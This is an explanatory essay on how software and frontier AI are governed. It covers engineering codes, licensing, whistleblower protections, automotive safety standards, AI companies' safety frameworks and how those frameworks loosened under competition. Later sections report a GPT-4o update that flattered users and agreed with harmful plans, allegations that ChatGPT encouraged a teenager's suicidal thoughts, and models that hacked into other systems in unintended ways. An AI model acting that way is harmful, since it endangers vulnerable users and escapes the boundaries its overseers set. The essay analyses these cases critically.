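Ordinary approval works poorly for software because a company may want to change a product every few weeks. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan still need the usual review.

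Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans and wants to retrain it every three months. The plan might require each version to miss fewer than 1 in 100 tumours. By the 3 / F rule, the company could show this with 300 scans of known tumours if the software found them all. The plan should also limit repeat attempts. A version that misses 1 tumour in 100 has about a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so if the company tried 20 such versions on fresh sets of scans, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would pass. If it reused the same scans, it could fit the software to them, and a pass would be even weaker evidence.

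There is little evidence yet on whether devices with these plans are safer or reach patients sooner. But the plans have a clear advantage over rules that freeze the software or let the maker change anything, because the FDA decides what counts as a good update before the company has a finished version it is eager to release.

Regulators could use similar plans for driverless cars, but they would have to choose the tests carefully. If a plan for Waymo's August 2025 update had required tests only of the predictions the update changed, those tests might have missed the school-bus problem. The plan would have needed to require the whole set of driving tests after each change, including one with a long wait behind a school bus.

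## What do professional duties and technical standards add?

If a regulator approves a plan for future software updates, someone still has to choose its tests. Legislators rarely know enough to do this, so they usually depend on engineers, who write their own codes of conduct and technical standards. These codes and standards are soft law, but they can still hold back a release if an engineer refuses to approve it, a customer insists on a standard, or the company's lawyers expect a jury to ask about one.

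### The duty to put the public first

The main American code, the National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", which places this duty above their duty to an employer. Engineers may approve only documents that meet the applicable standards. They may not sign plans in fields they don't understand, or plans that somebody else prepared without their supervision. If an employer overrules them and this endangers life or property, they must tell the employer and any other appropriate authority. If the employer insists on plans that break the standards, they must also withdraw from the project.

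These rules matter most where the law requires a licensed engineer's seal, as it generally does in American states for public works such as bridges. The builder can't start without the seal. An engineer who seals a dangerous plan may lose their licence and career, but may lose only one client by refusing. Any other engineer the client approaches would run the same risk by sealing it.

Most people who build automated systems don't have this protection, because most states exempt engineers whom manufacturers employ to design products from licensing. A carmaker can therefore release driving software without a licensed engineer's approval.

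An employee who refuses to help with a release may have to rely on the courts. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, but many states make an exception if the dismissal violates a clear public policy. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor had opposed testing a medicine on people because it contained a lot of saccharin, then a suspected cause of cancer. After the company took her off the project, she resigned and sued. New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can sometimes express public policy, but it found the Hippocratic oath too general to settle the dispute. It also noted that the FDA would have to review the proposed trial anyway. That second reason would not apply to a product that the company certifies itself.

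### Why most programmers have no licence

Texas became the first American state to license software engineers in 1998, according to NSPE (2018). The following year, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, opposed licensing as premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable.

NCEES, the council that runs the American engineering exams, offered a licensing exam in software engineering from 2013, but only 81 candidates took it in the first five sittings. NCEES ended the exam after April 2019. IEEE-USA InSight attributes part of the low turnout to a general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, which many good programmers had never studied for. A simpler explanation is that few employers or laws required the licence. Software engineers can still qualify for a licence through the computer engineering exam.

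Licensing would be harder to apply to driving software than to a bridge, because hundreds of people may write the software and it may change every month. NSPE's code lets one engineer coordinate a project while others seal the parts they prepared, but Waymo's school-bus fault arose when a change to one feature affected another. Each engineer could have honestly approved one part without noticing the danger. Someone would have to be responsible for testing the whole system after every update and have the power to stop the update.

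### Does a code change what developers do?

The ACM's code, revised in 2018, requires developers to reassess a system often as it changes in use if nobody can reliably predict its future risks. Otherwise, the system "should not be deployed". Members must report signs of danger, and may need to go outside the organisation if its leaders do nothing. An older code, ACM and IEEE-CS's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, allows engineers to approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe. But the heaviest penalty the ACM can impose is expulsion, and people can write software without being members.

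McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the ACM's code affects people's choices. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, while the others read that it rested on the ACM's code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, mostly based on dilemmas that developers had described online.

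The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With groups of about 50, a difference under roughly 20 percentage points would usually not be statistically significant, so the code could have improved one choice in ten without anyone detecting it. The comparison group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, which may have influenced its answers. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in other fields in which codes reduced unethical choices and two in which they did not. Still, publishing a code is a weak safeguard if a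 lead developer who has just read it is as willing to cheat a safety regulator as one who hasn't.

Knowing about a real scandal may help more than reading a code of ethics. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case, and none of them said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it. This was not a randomized comparison, so the students who mentioned the case may have differed in other ways. Still, teaching developers about Uber's crash and the 737 MAX alongside the code of ethics would take little effort.

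### What happens to engineers who object

Developers often recognise a problem but can't get anyone to fix it. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people about their past ethical concerns with software and interviewed 21 of them.

One interviewee, an engineer, worked on a program that helped decide who could get insurance. It rounded each property's location, so it could wrongly refuse people whose homes were near a boundary. The engineer, who had once lost belongings in a flood, suggested that the program answer "maybe" in such cases so somebody could check. The client refused, the engineer's manager threatened dismissal, and the engineer quit.

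Another interviewee had more success when he refused to rush out an update to hospital software because he thought doing so would endanger patients. He told a manager to fire him if necessary, and the managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. The engineer from the insurance case had also reported an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes, and the managers welcomed that warning and investigated. Several well-known crane accidents had just happened, and fixing the error did not threaten the product.

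In one study, engineers found it easier to object if they had savings, no dependants and a good chance of another job. Those whose visas depended on their employer had much less freedom to object, because losing the job could mean leaving the country. Resigning sometimes ended a project that relied on one person, but in other cases the company hired a replacement. People with concerns chose to take part, so the study can't show how common these experiences are, but it does help explain why a duty to refuse may achieve little unless somebody protects the person who refuses.

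A survey of developers in general suggests that most would comply with pressure to restrict people's freedoms. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, asked 421 developers around Silicon Valley how they would respond to such pressure, for example a request to build a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. Seventy-four percent said they would build it, and the rest said they would refuse or raise the issue with someone senior. The sample was not representative, and developers might react differently to software that could kill someone.

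Companies have made their responsible AI practices more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI. Early studies often found that a company's published principles had little to do with daily work. More recent ones describe compulsory checklists, internal audits and risk limits that a product must meet before release. Yet more than 120 of the papers found that staff lacked the expertise or training to do this work well, and many still reported weak organisational support. Only two of the studies used controlled experiments, so this research can't show which policies lead to safer products.

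Other recent studies attribute the problem to commercial pressure. The developers interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described workplaces that reward speed and measurable results over ethical reflection. Frimpong (2026) argues in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* that competition at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft can reduce ethics teams' influence on decisions while leaving the teams in place. That is plausible, but the study relies on public documents about companies with known controversies, so it can't show how often an ethics team stopped a release without the public knowing.

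### Three standards for automated cars

A developer with integrity still needs to know what to test. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander point out that a professional code governs how engineers behave but does not by itself constrain what the car does. Technical standards come closer to doing that, and three are especially important for automated cars.

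| Standard | Danger it covers | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | Electronics or software malfunctions | Rate each hazard and use stricter methods for the worse ones |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Everything works as designed, but the design can't handle the situation | Look for conditions that lead to harm, and reduce the risk from them |
| UL 4600 (2020) | Any danger from the automated product over its life | Write a safety case, have someone independent assess it, and check its claims in use |

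Under ISO 26262, engineers score each hazard for how severe the harm could be (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (up to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). If no score is zero, the total determines the level of care. A total of 10 requires level D, the strictest, 9 requires C, 8 requires B, and 7 requires A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality control.

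Suppose a fault stops a car from braking automatically in traffic. It scores 3 for severity and 4 for exposure, because the situation is common. If an attentive driver can easily press the brake pedal, it scores 1 for controllability, and the total of 8 leads to level B. In a car with no driver, the controllability score is 3, so the total rises to 10 and the requirement to level D, which makes the same fault much more expensive to guard against.

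At level D, dangerous random hardware failures should occur less than once in 100 million hours of operation. For a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that limit is about one failure every three years. The target does not cover software bugs, which are not random, so the standard instead specifies methods for designing, reviewing and testing software.

Uber's fatal crash in Arizona shows why ISO 26262 was not enough. No part broke, but Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of danger by having engineers reduce the number of known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. The search has no natural end, so the company has to argue that it has searched enough.

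Under UL 4600, a company puts these arguments into a safety case. The standard has long lists of things engineers might forget, such as poor maintenance or unusual road users, and the company must deal with each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The company must also take measurements after release that would reveal a false claim. For example, a company that claimed its cars rarely pass stopped school buses would have to count how often they do. But UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate, so a company can follow it carefully and still choose a level of risk that the public would reject.

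Committees write all three standards. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, draws its experts from national standards bodies, and many of these experts work for carmakers and their suppliers. The voting panel at UL, an American safety organisation, included companies, insurers, government bodies and universities. Philip Koopman, a frequent critic of the industry, led the drafting of UL 4600 and so has some stake in its success.

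No American federal law requires developers to follow any of the three. But carmakers often make ISO 26262 a condition of their contracts, so a supplier that ignores it may have trouble selling its parts. General-purpose AI has no equally specific standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and a company can be certified under it without showing that any particular model is safe.

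### How custom and standards become law

A company can be held liable even if it did what everyone else in its industry does. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard weather warnings by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. The tugs' owner argued that it had followed normal industry practice, since few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

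Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the formula for carelessness in *Carroll Towing*, ruled against the tugs. He accepted that common practice is usually a reasonable guide, but held that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Radios were cheap and could save a ship, so the tugs should have had them. By the same reasoning, even if no robotaxi company tested its cars on long waits behind school buses, skipping that test could still be unreasonable. Skipping it would be especially hard to defend after Waymo's recall, because every company then knew of the danger and the test was cheap.

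American courts usually let either side show a jury a technical standard as evidence of what a careful company would do. Following the standard is not a complete defence, and departing from it does not prove carelessness, since the company may have found a better method. ISO 26262 can therefore affect a lawsuit even if the company never agreed to follow it.

Doctors get more protection from custom, because courts usually judge them by what competent doctors normally do. Most American courts have declined to create a similar rule of "computer malpractice". Programmers have therefore avoided professional liability, but they can't insist that their profession alone sets the standard of care.

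British inspectors can use a standard as a benchmark once the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recognises it as good practice. The EU goes further by presuming that companies that follow official harmonised standards meet the legal requirements those standards cover, although authorities can challenge that presumption. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that these standards form part of EU law because they have legal effects. In 2024, it ruled that the Commission could not refuse public access to four toy safety standards. Without such access, people hurt by a product might have to pay to read the standards its maker followed, because standards bodies normally charge for their documents.

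### Protecting people who report danger

An engineer's duty to notify the authorities is of little use if doing so ends the engineer's career. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers picked at random from lists of well-known cases. Between 17 and 20 of them suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but more than 80 percent eventually went outside it. The lists favour famous people whose reports succeeded and mostly omit those whose reports failed, so these figures don't describe whistleblowers in general.

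The law often protects only people who report a crime or a broken rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes this focus in many existing protections. This leaves a serious gap for new technology, because releasing a dangerous system may be legal. Some older laws do protect people who report danger. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) cites rules that protect federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, and railway workers who report hazardous conditions.

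California adopted this approach for advanced AI in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act protects employees who report a reasonable belief that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or authority to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

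If the company punishes an employee for such a report, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This burden of proof helps employees because employers can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

The protection is narrow, however. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so a contractor or an ordinary programmer who discovers a problem may not qualify. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An engineer who feared that a model would kill five people would have to rely on other laws, and those may not help if the release is legal. The protection also does not cover reports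 to journalists.

*AI labs' internal channels*, a review of seven companies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, found that internal whistleblowing channels differed widely in what staff could report, how well the policies protected them and how independent the reviewers were. When campaigners launched *Call on AI Companies* in 2025, five of the six companies they targeted did not publish their whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI for sending reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned, according to The Information.

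Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty, as American financial regulators do. Car safety law already allows this, and in 2021 NHTSA paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai employee who had reported engine defects. Such a reward would be a weaker incentive under California's AI law, where the largest penalty is $1 million per violation. Even 30 percent of that might be less than the value of the shares an employee could lose. And if the reported danger is legal, there is no penalty to share. At AI developers, protection from dismissal and a regulator who acts on reports therefore probably matter more than rewards.

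### Who should write the standards?

Companies that write their own standards may use them to keep out rivals. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a small company had developed a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading competitor helped run the committee responsible for the part of the society's boiler code that covered such devices. The executive helped draft the society's answer to a question about them, and the competitor's sales staff used it to tell customers the new device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law.

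Professional codes can also serve the profession's financial interests. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers once banned engineers from competing on price, and the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. The concern about cheap work had some basis, but the ban also kept engineers' fees high.

Standards can also be too weak. Committees usually look for broad agreement, so a company that would find a strict requirement expensive has a good chance of softening it. Large companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings, which start-ups, pedestrians' groups and benefit claimants usually can't. A weak standard is worse than useless if it gives companies a legal presumption of safety or reassures a jury.

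The reply is that outsiders often don't know what can go wrong. People who have worked with dirty sensors or confused remote assistants are the most likely to think of them. When governments write detailed rules on their own, they can also lock in old designs, as NHTSA's headlight standard did. The later headlight test suggests a better arrangement, in which SAE's engineers did most of the technical work and NHTSA could correct the part that was too weak.

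Knowing how a system fails doesn't qualify someone to decide how many failures other people should accept. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) finds that AI developers' values differ significantly from the general public's. The difference doesn't make the developers wrong, but it is a reason not to let them choose the acceptable risk for everyone else. Britain's law on automated vehicles divides the work sensibly. Parliament chose the careful and competent driver as the standard, and engineers can now help work out how to test for it.

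## Do AI companies' own safety commitments hold under competition?

Britain's Parliament decided how safe an automated car must be, but no legislature has done the same for general-purpose AI models. The companies that build the most capable ones, known as frontier models, have mostly set their own limits in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A framework is roughly a promise to hold a model back if it becomes too dangerous. A company that keeps that promise could fall behind its competitors, and all three companies now make allowance for what their rivals do.

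### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with capability thresholds, abilities that would make a model dangerous without safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help with chemical or biological weapons.

The company then tests its models for these abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an alert threshold, meant to warn the company if a model might reach the dangerous level before its next full assessment. The tests have to err on the side of caution, because outsiders may work much harder than the company's testers did to bring out a dangerous ability.

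A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. When the threshold concerns weapons, these include software that blocks dangerous requests, checks on users who want fewer restrictions, and security to prevent theft of the model's weights. Someone then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also requires a safety case at its critical levels.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development too. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

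| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Main dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control |
| Who approves a release | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | "The appropriate governance function" |
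| If a rival has weaker safeguards | May lower its own, on conditions | Does not promise to delay | May treat the extra risk from its own model as low |

All three companies leave the decision to their own people. A committee of OpenAI's board can overrule its managers. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors, must both approve a decision that relies heavily on comparing the company's models with those of rivals. Google does not name the members of its governance function, and a review of the document, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls its governance section thin.

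No framework sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or a minimum number of days for testing. OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google has to reduce it to "an acceptable level". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that OpenAI's version isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. An inspector applying ALARP can at least argue with a company about k, but it is hard to show that a company has broken a rule when the company itself defines the rule's main terms.

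### What if a rival is less careful?

In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a clause that lets it relax its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has never used the clause.

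This makes some sense, because if anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, an extra safeguard on OpenAI's protects few people. Google similarly treats weaker safeguards on comparable public models as evidence that releasing its own model would add little risk.

The argument that a release adds little risk fails when every company uses it. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is zero if no unprotected model is available, 2 percent if one is, and 2.2 percent if two are. A company about to release the second model can truthfully say that it adds only 0.2 percentage points. Once both are out, the first company can say the same, because withdrawing its model would lower the risk by only 0.2 points. Yet the two models together account for the whole 2.2 percent.

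OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than a rival only slows the weakening of its safeguards. If its filters block 99 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's block 50 percent, OpenAI could drop to 60 percent and still be the more careful company. Whether it could go that far would depend on its own estimate of the overall risk.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. However, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a careless rival was about to pass the same threshold, an exception much like OpenAI's.

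Few people seem to have paid much attention to the footnote. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

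Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew its promise to stop before anyone could find out whether it would keep it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw this as a broken commitment. Anthropic made the change openly and explained it, which is better than quietly ignoring the old policy. But a promise to stop is useful to others mainly because they can rely on it when stopping becomes expensive.

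The new policy still contains some promises to delay. They apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace its entire research staff at a similar cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every rival | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
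| Every rival at this level has strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes a close race, which is when the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model cuts its precautions most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and since April 2026 its policy has stated explicitly that it is free to. Anthropic always had that freedom, so the statement adds nothing that a rival or regulator could rely on.

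### Moving the threshold

A company can also weaken a promise by changing when it applies. Anthropic (2026) concluded on February 10, 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July.

The July version clarifies that AI progress has to accelerate overall to meet the threshold. If research would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI, and AI tools bring it back to normal, the tools have doubled its speed, but the model has not crossed the threshold unless it could also replace the researchers. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this, since it wants to detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. The definition also determines when the promises to delay apply and when Anthropic must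 get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report.

The timing of an earlier change is harder to defend. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic decided that its stricter security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that very few employees could steal a model. That may be correct, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to assume so when it changed the requirement so soon before it had to meet it.

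### Days of testing instead of months

A company can also keep its framework unchanged but spend less time on the tests. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report. People involved said that the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of that model's dangerous abilities only after two months.

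The tests themselves also drew complaints. OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could retrain a model to help with biological weapons, but the newspaper found that the company had done this only for older, less capable models. Some tests also used checkpoints, unfinished versions that OpenAI changed before release.

OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient by automating it, and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests do save time, because a computer can run in an afternoon what would take a group of people weeks. But somebody has to think of a danger before a computer can test for it, and automation does much less to speed that up. OpenAI had to pause its long-running model in July 2026 because of behaviour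 that its tests were not designed to find.

Outsiders know little about testing times in 2026, because companies seldom publish how long testers had with the final version of a model. OpenAI's dates for Astra, an upcoming model, give a rough idea. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, reported that further tests had confirmed this. OpenAI therefore spent up to 25 days settling this one question, on top of any earlier testing.

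More frequent testing isn't always better. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, so it changed the interval to six months in 2024. It also admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

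### GPT-4o

The most serious public accusation of rushed testing concerns an earlier model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024, the day before a major Google event. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch before Google, and that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods.

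These are allegations, and OpenAI denied in a November 2025 court filing that it had caused the death. It argued that Raine had misused the product and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that some employees felt rushed by the one-week schedule, but OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

Even if the family proves that OpenAI hurried, more time might not have prevented the death. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Extra weeks would have helped only if testers had used them to hold long conversations with the model while posing as people in distress.

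OpenAI released a later GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The rollout finished on April 25, 2025. OpenAI had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, even when they described harmful plans or delusions. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and it released the update because automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. It later called this the wrong decision.

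OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after the rollout finished. It could do this because the model ran on its own computers and the fault was so obvious that users posted examples online within hours. It then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

OpenAI's safety framework would not have caught either problem, because it covers only severe, large-scale harm. OpenAI had also narrowed that coverage ten days before the update that made its model flatter users. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Flattering a user is different from swaying an election, but a team that tests for persuasion might have noticed the flattery sooner.

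### When companies held models back

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It instead gave access to a limited group of companies and organisations, including its competitors Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. In this staged release, repairs made during the first stage reduced the danger of the next.

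Anthropic gave up many potential customers by restricting its model, though its policy, which has no threshold for hacking, didn't require this. Companies can evidently show restraint without a written rule. But the restriction protected people only until someone else built a similar model. Less than five months later, OpenAI announced that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

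OpenAI had slowed down in August because its models had been involved in a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because Astra was approaching the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it did smaller ones to gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

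OpenAI also began monitoring much more of its training and testing, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitor flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a better stopping rule than most because pausing is the default. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also plans to revise its framework.

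The prospect of a Critical rating under the framework led OpenAI to take costly precautions before release. But much of the delay came after a breach. The rules had not been strict enough to prevent it, partly because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's latest decision is a better test, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says no incident prompted it. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay and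 is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks. Shares in Anthropic, which had gone public earlier in November, rose about 7 percent when trading opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish a company for waiting.

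Anthropic may not have acted entirely by choice. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with it, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. If this pressure contributed to the delay, then public criticism can partly substitute for a penalty. It works best on a company that has built its reputation on safety.

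Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears on average once in 30 days of testing, at random times. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − e^(−t/30) after t days:

| Wait | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|
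| 14 days | 37% |
| 60 days | 86% |
| 90 days | 95% |

By this calculation, Anthropic's 14-day trial would usually miss a problem that the proposed law's 60 days would usually catch. The difference is a fair measure of how much more delay a company will accept when its rivals have to accept it too.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. The controls should also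 stop models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways, as models from several signatories had recently done.

The accord has no stated penalty and creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a September poll in which 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

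The original text had no deadlines. In early December, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

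An auditor could be very useful to a board that would otherwise hear only from managers with a launch date to meet. Without one, the board could miss a serious risk, just as Boeing's chief engineer did not hear that MCAS relied on one sensor. But the AI company chooses and pays the auditor, and it writes the standards the auditor will check. Under the accord, the company could also release a model the day after receiving a damning audit.

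### What can the law enforce?

California and the European Union have turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act also protects some whistleblowers.

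The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce risks to society at large, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused to sign. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can order the company to restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

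| | White House accord | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it | Nobody | The state's attorney general | The European Commission |
| Largest penalty | None stated | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| Does anyone outside the company have to approve a release? | No | No | No |

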